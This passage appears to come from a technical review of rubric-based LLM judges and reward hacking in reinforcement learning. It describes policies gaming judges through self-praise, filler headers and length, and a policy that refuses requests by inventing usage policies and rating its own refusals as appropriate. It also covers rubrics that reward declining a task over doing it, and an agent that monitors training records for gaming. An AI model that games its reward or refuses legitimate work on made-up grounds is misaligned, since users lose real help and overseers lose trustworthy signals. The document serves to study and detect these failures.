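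An obvious remedy is to ask the judge about each criterion in a separate call. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper models and 125 essays. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six models. If these correlations were between errors, the effective-number formula would make the five scores equivalent to 2.2 independent scores in a single call and 3.0 in separate calls. The gain is large for such a simple change, although the test was exploratory and added after the main study.

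Marking each criterion in a separate call doesn't seem to make the individual marks more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three fast, lower-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek mark about 5,000 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The answers came from nine datasets with human judgements, including chemistry answers, essays and medical conversations. Each model marked every pair twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call for the whole rubric.

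Only four of these 27 comparisons of accuracy showed a clear difference. Marking the whole rubric raised accuracy by about six percentage points for two models on learners' essays. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for one model on long answers to everyday questions, and by 4.5 points for another on chatbot replies.

Switching from separate calls to whole-rubric calls did change 12% to 24% of the models' marks, depending on the model, while repeating the whole-rubric calls changed 7% to 14%. Accuracy can stay the same while mistakes become less correlated, so these results are compatible with Sunkavalli's. Separate calls look worth paying for when criteria overlap, because the correlation matters most there. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google models, mainly because a judge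 has to write out a verdict on every criterion either way.

However, the five essay competencies were different qualities. With two near-duplicate criteria, the judge sees the same reply and almost the same question, so it may make the same mistake in both calls. Rewording can change marks to some extent. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. But this doesn't show that a mistake made under one wording tends to disappear under another.

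Asking the same question twice helps even less. Averaging repeated calls made the essay scores steadier but left each judge's typical bias in place. Between 38% and 100% of the variation between calls came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A developer could remove that variation by changing the setting, without adding any criteria.

### Planting a bias and watching training find it

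Marks on a fixed set of essays can't show which mistakes a policy will learn to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study this by giving the reward a known bias. One judge scores the answer against the rubric as usual. A second judge looks only for a planted feature, such as praise of the answer itself, and the reward becomes

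reward = rubric score + α × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

with α set to 0.5 in the main runs. The rubric score then serves as an estimate of true quality. It has biases of its own, but it differed from the researchers' own scores by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a small check.

Wang and colleagues trained the policy, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They planted four kinds of bias on each dataset, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

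| Dataset | What earned the bonus | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | A polite or reassuring ending | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Phrases like "feel free" at the end | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words related to "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A rigid three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Praise of the answer itself | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Praise of the answer itself | 478 | 0.53 |
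| VerInstruct | A warm tone | No gaming | – |
| HealthBench | A particular format | No gaming | – |

The researchers dated the start of gaming to the first step at which the reward exceeded the rubric score by a minimum average amount and the shortcut appeared in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share, and used the step that came up most often.

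The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A value of 0.5 means the odds were half as high in good answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that training finds a bias sooner when the feature goes together with real success, because training then reinforces both at once. But even the highest ratios are close to 1, so the quickly found features were hardly more common in good answers than in bad ones. The results may only show that training took longer to find features that were more common in bad answers. Both readings are tentative because there were only six runs.

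Once gaming had begun, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part structure. That structure was also the hardest to produce, as the policy succeeded only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

The damage was sometimes severe. Ordinary rubric training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

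Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the start of gaming from the training records. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate rubric score or the planted bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at different steps, and then searched more closely around the point where it began to spread. The best version of the agent was within 16 steps of the reference starting point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the shortcut spread slowly. Simpler monitors that examined sampled steps in isolation missed three of the six cases. Gaming occurred in all six runs, so the test did not measure false alarms.

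### What would a planted bias do to near-duplicates?

The CHERRL bonus applies to the whole reply, but a similar bias could affect a single requirement. Suppose the judge credits the dose in the fever rubric whenever a reply says "you can give the medicine with confidence", even if the reply contains no dose. The phrase would earn the following reward:

| Dose criteria | Bias affects every wording | Bias affects one wording |
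|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three, sharing the original weight | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Three, each with the original weight | 0.50 | 0.17 |

If the bias affects every wording, near-duplicates only change the weights, like the perfect copies described earlier. Near-duplicates help if the bias affects only one wording, because a correct dose then earns three times as much as the phrase. A judge biased towards confident or self-congratulatory replies will probably favour them however the dose criterion is worded, so the first column seems more realistic for such biases. The second is more plausible if the judge misreads one particular sentence.

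In Wang and colleagues' tests, raising α, which sets the size of the bonus, from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of gaming with "feel free" phrases from step 133 to step 70. Gaming with the three-part structure started at step 262 instead of step 316, then spread at about the same pace. Near-duplicates could therefore make gaming start earlier if they triple the weight of a biased requirement, or later if they reduce the value of a shortcut. However, even the smallest bonus tested led to gaming on both tasks.

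The slow spread of the three-part structure is another reason to prefer criteria that require different evidence. The calculation behind the dose is harder to imitate than a confident phrase, although a judge's general bias towards confident replies could affect the mark for the calculation too.

### Do other judges make different mistakes?

Giving each dose criterion to a different judge should help if only one model has the bias. But language models learn from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes.

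Kohli's study of nine judges from seven model families measured this on questions with known answers. In the main task, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number mentioned earlier, 2.18 to two decimal places, comes from this task.

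The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates on easy, medium and hard questions but made mistakes independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The nine judges were all wrong together on 51 questions, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

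More variety in the panel made little difference. The judges' errors were only slightly more similar within a family than between families, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Prompting the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led to the same wrong answers.

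More complex voting methods did not help much either. Weighting each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy raised overall accuracy only to 72.2%, even though this method used the correct answers to set the weights. A method that estimated each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone did worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%. Across four datasets, the best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

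Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

Judges with a different design might do better. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets with graded scales, and checked whether the three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer.

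| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures already allow for how often each language model gives the same wrong answer elsewhere for the same criterion and human score. More expensive models from the same three developers still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model therefore saved money, but when the fallback was one of the cheaper models, it added at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over the best single judge.

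Not all of these were clear mistakes. Jev made 72 confident errors on answers that several people had rated, and those people disagreed with each other on 62 of them. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the human raters knew but that were missing from the written criteria. If so, adding another judge would not fix the problem, but rewriting the criteria would correct all the judges at once.

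A second judge can still be worth having. At the average correlation Kohli measured, two judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, and the next seven together add less than one more. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows why a second judge can do something that more questions cannot. It studies benchmarks on which one judge scores several AI systems, and finds that reliability has a ceiling however many prompts the benchmark contains:

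ceiling = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

Here σₛ² is the variance in the systems' quality, and σₛⱼ² is the variance caused by a judge's particular preference for some systems over others. In one example, two judges with 30 prompts reached the same reliability, 0.75, as one judge with 77 prompts. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of prompts. The example added prompts rather than criteria, but adding criteria should have the same limit if the judge's preference affects every criterion.

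### When the answers are written for the judge

Kohli's tasks were classifications and choices between two existing answers. Nobody had optimised the material in those tasks, or in Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, against the judges. The results show how often judges share ordinary mistakes, but judges could share mistakes more or less often on the unusual replies that training favours.

One training experiment shows that a shortcut learned from one judge can work on others. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to imitate the reasoning and scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. They then trained a policy, Llama-3.1-8B, on the small judge's scores.

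The policy learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a usage policy. It invented a usage policy to fit each request and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The larger model also gave these refusals high scores, which is not very surprising because it had taught the small judge. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on creative writing.

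This is only one exploit, and newer judges may reject it, but using three different models to judge the criteria would not have guaranteed protection. A specific criterion, such as whether the reply contains the story the user asked for, might have worked better than another rating of overall quality, as long as the policy's praise of its own refusal didn't also sway the judge on that criterion.

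*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that developers can train a system against any automatic safeguard, even an ensemble of judges, but not against human judgement. This claim seems too strong for requirements a program can check exactly. A policy trained against a table of safe doses can pass the check only by stating a dose that the table allows.

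## Is a rubric better with its overlaps removed or kept?

Language models now write many training rubrics, and the criteria in these rubrics often overlap. Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method from 2026, deletes criteria that largely overlap with others and gives correlated ones less weight, while Multi-Role Rubric Generation, from the same year, deletes only exact duplicates. Both produce rubrics that outperform those a model writes in a single pass, so the results seem to conflict on whether overlap is a fault.

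### Splitting broad criteria and deleting repeats

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, start by showing a language model the prompt and eight sample answers and asking for a list of criteria. They then repeat three steps:

1. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model writes two more specific ones, because the original is too broad to separate good answers from better ones.
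2. A filter removes misaligned criteria, meaning those that favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over answers from the much stronger GPT-4o.
3. Another filter asks a language model whether an existing criterion covers at least 70% of a new one's meaning, or whether one is just a narrower or broader version of the other. If so, the new criterion goes.

The loop stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On one benchmark the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

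In the fever rubric, most replies would probably name some warning signs, so the loop might split the warning-signs criterion into one about dehydration and one about trouble breathing. It would then reject "The reply lists symptoms that should worry the parent". The fate of the check of the dose per kilogram is harder to predict. That check requires different evidence, but a model could easily read it as a narrower version of "the dose is correct" and delete it. The 70% is a model's estimate of shared meaning and isn't calculated from the marks.

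### What the error bound rewards

Shen and colleagues justify this design with an upper limit on how often a rubric prefers the worse of two answers. Slightly simplified, it is

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ × (w′μ)² / (w′Σw))

Treat each criterion as a vote for one of the two answers. The terms are then:

- w is the list of weights.
- μ is the list of edges. A criterion's edge is how often it favours the better answer minus how often it favours the worse one, so a criterion that is right 75% of the time has an edge of 0.5.
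- w′μ is the sum of the edges, each multiplied by its weight. It measures the rubric's total signal.
- Σ contains the variance of each criterion's errors and the covariance of every pair.
- w′Σw is the variance of the error in the weighted total.

A new criterion with a positive edge adds signal, but if its errors correlate with the others' it also adds a lot of noise. When all m criteria have the same weight, edge μ, error variance σ² and correlation ρ, the limit becomes

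exp(−½ × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) × μ²/σ²)

The middle term is the effective number from earlier. Suppose twenty criteria are each right 75% of the time, and σ² is 1, its maximum. The error limit is 8% if their errors are independent and 59% if their errors correlate at 0.2. A coin toss is wrong only 50% of the time, so the 59% limit gives no useful guarantee.

The weights that minimise the limit depend on the edges, which are unknown without labelled answers. Shen and colleagues therefore use weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a list of ones. This method, which they call whitening, removes the correlations and then gives the resulting components equal weight.

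Suppose a rubric has two dose checks whose errors correlate at 0.8 and one unrelated check of organisation, all with the same error variance. Whitening gives the checks weights of 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the two dose checks carry 60% of the total weight. They would carry 67% under equal weights and, if all three edges were equal, 53% under the weights that minimise the limit. Whitening therefore removes only part of the double counting. As the correlation between copies' errors approaches 1, a group of n copies still has √n times the weight of a single criterion, so nine copies would count three times as much as one.

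Whitening has two other weaknesses. The limit depends on correlations between errors, but Shen and colleagues estimate Σ from scores on unlabelled answers, and those scores also correlate when two criteria both track quality. The method therefore partly discounts real agreement. It also gives full weight to a criterion that the judge marks at random, because that criterion correlates with nothing.

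For gaming, the most important assumption is that every edge is positive, meaning that each criterion tends to favour the better reply. This may hold for ordinary answers but fail during training. If the policy starts writing confident replies that contain no dose, and the dose criterion credits them anyway, that criterion favours the worse reply. Adding more criteria with the same fault could then make the verdict worse, and the limit does not rule this out.

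### How accurate were the cleaned-up rubrics?

Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the correct answer from each of 350 pairs, and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of about 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers. With GPT-4o both writing the rubrics and judging, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
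| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| One pass, from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| One pass, with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Full loop, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Full loop, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Full loop, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

On JudgeBench, most of the improvement over no rubric came from showing the model sample answers. Splitting and filtering together added 3.2 points, and correlation-aware weights added another 3.3, or about 12 pairs. The PPE figures are better evidence because that set is much larger. There the loop added 6.5 points to the one-pass rubric, and the weights added 2.5.

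Shen and colleagues also varied how many rejected proposals the loop allowed before stopping. Raising the limit from 15 to 20 let in more criteria. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with correlation-aware weights, as one would expect if the late additions mostly repeated earlier criteria. However, accuracy with equal weights also fell from 68.6% to 67.4% between 5 and 10 rejections, so some of the movement is probably noise.

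The choice of sample answers mattered more than the weights. When GPT-4o wrote all of the sample answers, instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro writing half, accuracy with equal weights fell to 57.4%, hardly better than with no rubric.

Shen and colleagues trained policies on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using a variant of GRPO. The reward of one policy, Qwen3-4B, rose by about 150% to 160% with correlation-aware weights, compared with 10% to 20% with simpler rubrics. These gains are weak evidence of quality, because each policy's reward came from its own rubric and a policy can also raise its reward by gaming that rubric. Scores on separate benchmarks are more informative. BiGGen Bench covers general open-ended tasks, and HealthBench-Hard is a difficult part of HealthBench.

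| Policy and benchmark | Before training | One-pass rubric with samples | Full loop, equal weights | Full loop, correlation-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | 77.9 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BiGGen Bench | 67.0 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 55.9 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 37.1 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 49.3 |

The last two columns differ only in how the weights treat correlated criteria, and the correlation-aware version always scores 1.5 to 2.5 points higher. This is the most direct evidence that double counting makes a trained policy somewhat worse. It doesn't show whether correlation-aware weights reduced gaming, because both benchmarks also use a model to judge answers against written criteria.

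### The overlap filter on its own

No experiment in the paper or its appendices runs the loop without its overlap filter, so the gain from splitting and filtering could come entirely from the more specific criteria or from removing the misaligned ones.

The filter also misses many near-duplicates. For example, a final rubric for an essay about monkeys has one criterion on their role in "maintaining ecological balance and biodiversity" and another on their role in "facilitating biodiversity", both through interactions with other species. Correlation-aware weights may have helped partly because so many of these overlaps remained.

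Another of the published rubrics shows a different risk, that new criteria can dilute the user's main request. A user asked for the shortest possible email selling a service that speeds up websites. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a rule against technical detail. The final rubric has 30, and the only one mainly about brevity sets no word limit. Others reward an analogy, a case study, statistics, and the names of specific techniques such as caching. With equal weights, brevity's share of the reward would fall from a seventh to a thirtieth, and a policy could collect most of the other marks by writing more. Deleting repeats did not prevent this, because the new criteria are mostly different from each other.

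### Keeping what several roles repeat

*Many Voices, One Reward* introduced Multi-Role Rubric Generation, in which a language model writes criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role contributes three to seven criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and the method pools the lists, keeping any overlaps. The paper treats agreement between roles as a sign of importance. It also argues that a model asked to merge similar criteria would introduce its own biases.

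To test this, the researchers had a language model merge the pooled list. They used JudgeBench and RewardBench-2, where a judge has to score correct answers above at least three wrong ones. Accuracy, in per cent, was lower with merging in every case:

| Judge model | RewardBench-2, merged | RewardBench-2, kept | JudgeBench, merged | JudgeBench, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.2 | 51.2 | 47.1 | 55.1 |
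| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 65.1 |

With two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, merging cost more than 12 points on both benchmarks.

These are big losses, but merging did more than remove repeats. The instructions told the model to delete both criteria whenever two contradicted each other and to return no more than 20, although five roles could produce up to 35. Some requirements may therefore have disappeared. Deleting contradictory pairs could do particular harm in training. If one criterion requires the reply to explain every warning sign and another requires it to be short enough for a worried parent to read in a minute, each limits the other's effect on length. With both deleted, the reward no longer depends on length.

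Merging also changed the weights, since a requirement that three roles had listed now counted once. It shortened the list too, which makes ties more likely, and RewardBench-2 counts a tie as an error. JudgeBench may do the same, since two of the merged rubrics scored below 50% there on a choice between two answers. Near-duplicates with slightly different marks can break a tie, and even breaking ties at random would raise accuracy on such a test. In training, such random differences would only add noise to the reward.

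Another comparison in the same paper separates repetition from variety more clearly. With Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers ran one generic evaluator five times and pooled the results as they had for the five roles.

| Source of the criteria | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generic evaluator, once | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Generic evaluator, five times | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| Five roles | 51.2 | 55.1 |

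Repeating the rubric added about four points on each benchmark, while using five roles added 11 and 14. The repeated rubric was probably about as long as the five-role one, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The extra gain seems to come from the roles' added coverage, which makes the case for overlap weaker than the merging test suggests.

The paper also reports training results for Qwen2.5-3B, whose average on HealthBench-Hard rose from 25.6 to 32.1 with rewards from the five roles and to 28.7 with the best single-evaluator rubric. The five roles' lead over that rubric came mainly from communication (55.1 against 43.0) and following instructions (42.0 against 35.5). Their scores were slightly lower for accuracy (24.3 against 25.8) and completeness (18.7 against 19.5). Both the educator and the linguist concentrate on how clearly an answer explains things, so their overlapping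 criteria may have shifted the reward towards presentation. The differences in accuracy and completeness are small and could be chance, but they are a reason to doubt that agreement between roles reliably identifies what matters most.

### Bad answers that pass the rubric

*Many Voices, One Reward* includes one direct test of gaming. For each of 400 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B wrote a single-evaluator rubric and a five-role rubric. For each rubric, GPT-4o then wrote an answer meant to meet every criterion while being as poor as possible in every respect the rubric left out. GPT-4o then rated the overall quality of both answers from 0 to 10, where a higher rating means that the rubric left less room for a bad answer. The paper reports that answers could score well on single-evaluator rubrics despite being low quality.

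The test is a sensible way to look for gaps, but it can't show whether overlap protects against a judge's mistakes. The instructions asked for answers that really met the criteria, so an extra check of a requirement already on the list would have made no difference. The procedure also doesn't check that the answers passed their rubrics. And GPT-4o could read the whole rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover it from rewards.

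One published example suggests that overlapping criteria can open a gap of their own. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single-evaluator rubric gives the maximum weight to listing them all, which rewards an answer for claiming to do something impossible. The five-role rubric corrects this, but does it several times over:

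| What the criteria reward | Criteria | Points out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that the request is too broad | 2 | 6 |
| Offering a method in place of a full list | 1 | 3 |
| Avoiding unsupported, speculative or misleading claims | 4 | 11 |
| Defining the terms | 1 | 3 |
| Flagging outdated data | 1 | 2 |

An answer could earn the first 20 points by declining the full task, outlining a method and making hardly any claims. The answer printed as passing this rubric does roughly that. It calls a complete analysis impractical and describes what a better answer would contain, but names no companies. Policies in the first checklist experiments similarly wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Each criterion is reasonable by itself, but together they reward caution much more than content.

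### Can both results be right?

The two methods treat repeats differently, but both produce longer rubrics that cover more, and coverage could explain most of their advantage over a single pass. The best version of the removal method also keeps correlated criteria but gives them less weight. The results don't contradict each other, because merging criteria can lower accuracy by losing coverage, and double counting also lowers it.

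Other groups' results make it hard to attribute the gains to the deletions. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the splitting and filtering loop on human preferences between pieces of code. Its judge agreed with people 60.4% of the time without a rubric, but only 51.6% with the loop's criteria weighted equally, and 55.0% when a language model set the weights. The criteria improved on the no-rubric result only when the judge compared the two answers directly on each criterion and then weighed up those verdicts itself, which raised agreement to 61.8%.

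In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) focus on finding gaps in a rubric and have no separate step for deleting repeats. In one step, a model writes deliberately weak answers, a reviewer identifies what is wrong with them, and any fault the rubric missed becomes a new criterion. This step raised the rank correlation with expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. Adding supposedly non-redundant criteria from spare drafts of the same rubric had barely changed the correlation, from 0.364 to 0.362.

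Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench prompts with their own rubrics and, separately, with rubrics from the removal method with correlation-aware weights. On 500 new prompts, the model trained with their rubrics scored 4.5% higher in relative terms against physicians' criteria, and it stayed ahead when two other judges scored the same answers. Their rubrics use simple importance weights of 5, 3 and 1 and don't adjust for correlation. Finding missing criteria may therefore help more than discounting repeated ones, although the two sets of rubrics differed in too many ways to be sure.

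Showing that a rubric works without some of its criteria doesn't settle whether they should be removed. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted criteria from the data used to train a reward model. Its accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%, and they concluded that many of the criteria were redundant. But a criterion meant to catch the rare answer that games another criterion would also look redundant on ordinary answers.

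### Keeping the checks and limiting their weight

A developer can include several checks of the dose without letting it dominate the reward by fixing their total weight in advance. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI-built financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, fixes the weight of each category, so adding criteria to a category divides its share more finely without increasing it. Someone has to decide how much each category matters, but can do so without estimating correlations.

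*MatrixReward* (2026) adjusts the weights during training. It gives a criterion more weight if the policy's current replies differ on it and those differences correlate weakly with the other criteria. As with whitening, this measure would favour a criterion marked at random, so the method combines it with importance weights set when the rubric was written.

However, explicit importance weights are not very reliable. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* compares the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The correlation averaged only 0.195 and was negative in 10 of the rubrics. Agreement between several roles might therefore add useful information about importance, but a developer could use it to set one weight without keeping every near-duplicate.

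### The missing experiment

No published training run appears to vary overlap while keeping coverage, total weights and the judge fixed. The merging test in *Many Voices, One Reward* used fixed answers, and the correlation-aware runs of Shen and colleagues changed the weights but not the criteria. In one run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, duplicate criteria (11.3% of the total) had a weight of zero. But that run also tripled the weight of critical criteria, ignored formatting and penalised needless tests, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the duplicates.

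A direct test would train three policies on different versions of the same rubric. The first version would check each requirement once, the second would check it twice using paraphrases of the same criterion, and the third would check it twice using criteria that need different evidence. Each requirement would have the same total weight in all three versions. A reference judge and people reading a sample of the answers would track quality as the reward rose. If only the third policy's answers kept improving for longer, the benefit would come from the different evidence rather than from repetition.

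## What does training do with near-duplicate criteria?

*Rubric Dropout* provides the closest evidence on overlap in training. It tests whether policies game a rubric less when only a random subset of its criteria counts at each step. It also compares leaving out near-duplicates one by one with leaving them out together, which helps show what effect a remaining copy has.

### How rubric dropout works

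At each training step, the method ignores the marks for a random subset of a prompt's criteria. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the reply meets. With a dropout rate of one half, about 15 of a rubric's 30 criteria count. At least three criteria always stay, so the method could drop at most one of the four in the fever rubric.

The same selection of criteria applies to every reply to a prompt. Otherwise, GRPO might compare one reply's score for the dose with another's score for its headings. The judge still marks the whole rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging.

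On average over many selections, dropout shrinks every reply's lead over its group by the same factor, and GRPO's rescaling largely cancels that factor. The average incentive therefore stays about the same, as it does for a worker who faces uncertain weights but cares only about average pay. What dropout adds is noise. Before the rescaling,

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + … + wₖ²dₖ²)

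Here f is the dropout rate, each w is a weight and each d is the reply's mark on a criterion minus the group's average mark. Suppose every weight is 1 and f is one half. A reply that scores 0.6 above its group's average on a single criterion has an average lead of 0.3 under dropout, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A reply that scores 0.2 above average on each of three criteria has the same average lead, but a standard deviation of 0.17.

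The researchers suggest that this noise slows learning from a score advantage that depends on one criterion, so it holds back shortcuts more than broad improvements. They offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established it.

### What happened without dropout

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics averaging about 30 criteria and science rubrics averaging about 27. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model that costs 20 times as much per token. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the trained models' answers to prompts from outside the training data. The medical models answered the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, and the science models answered 368 from ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

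In the ordinary medical run with the 8B policy, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak of 67.5%.

Both judges applied the same criteria to these answers, so the widening gap comes from how they marked, not from anything missing in the training rubrics. A constant difference in strictness couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. The reference judge could still have been unusually harsh on the style the policy drifted towards, but the answers also suggest gaming. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer hit the length limit.

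### What dropout changed

Dropout had little effect on a policy's best score but a larger effect on how much of that score the policy kept as training continued. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8B policies, in per cent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
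| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

At the 50% rate, the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the reference judge rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The reward on the full training rubrics hardly changed. In science, the biggest gains were on criteria that require analysis. At step 600, the reference judge passed 55.9% of criteria requiring a comparison, up from 41.9%, while the pass rate for criteria requiring an example rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%.

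Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science policy trained with half its criteria left out still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600. In medicine, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have worked about as well as dropout, although finding that checkpoint requires a reference judge. Dropout's advantage persisted when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training prompts.

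Almost every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated only one dropout setting, the 4B medical policy with half the criteria left out. Its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Chance could therefore explain the 8B medical policy's two-point gain, but it is less likely to explain the seven-point gain in science. Across both subjects and all three sizes, 11 of the 12 main dropout runs had a higher late score than the run without dropout, and the twelfth tied.

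It is also unclear whether changing the selection matters. Six hundred steps cover the training prompts only about 1.3 times. During the first pass each prompt gets one random selection, which is equivalent to training on permanently shortened rubrics, and the scores had already begun to separate by the end of that pass. A run that permanently deleted a random half of each rubric would show how much of the benefit comes from drawing a new selection each time, but the paper doesn't include one.

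Leaving out criteria can also lower quality when the judge is more reliable. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* used GPT-5.5 as the judge. When the judge marked only a random half of the criteria, ordinary GRPO training ended 2.3 points lower on average across four datasets. Those scores count how many criteria the answers met on the same kinds of rubric the policy had trained on, so they measure what the policy failed to learn and provide little evidence about gaming.

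### Why a surviving copy matters

Suppose a rubric states the dose requirement three times in similar words, and one vague sentence earns all three marks. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability one half, all three copies disappear in only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of steps. In the other 87.5%, at least one copy remains, and because GRPO rescales rewards, a single copy can be enough to reinforce the sentence at full strength.

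Near-duplicates also make a shortcut look like a broad improvement. In the example above, a lead spread over three criteria had a standard deviation of 0.17 instead of 0.3, so dropout disturbed it less. A vague sentence that meets three dose criteria is protected from dropout in the same way, even though it doesn't improve the reply.

Block dropout, the paper's second method, groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a whole. The three dose criteria then disappear together in 50% of steps, and the standard deviation of the sentence's lead goes back up to 0.3.

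The researchers measured how much of a dropped criterion's signal survives in the remaining criteria, which they call leakage. For each dropped criterion, they found the remaining criterion whose marks correlated with it most strongly, and averaged those correlations. On saved science answers, leakage was 41% when they dropped criteria separately and 7% when they dropped them in groups. The 7% is a best case, because they built these groups from the marks, while the groups in training came only from the criteria's wording. The sample was also small, with 16 answers to each of eight questions.

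In training, dropping whole groups gave higher late scores than dropping the same share of criteria separately. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Policy | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| 4B | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| 1.7B | +1.9 | +2.2 |

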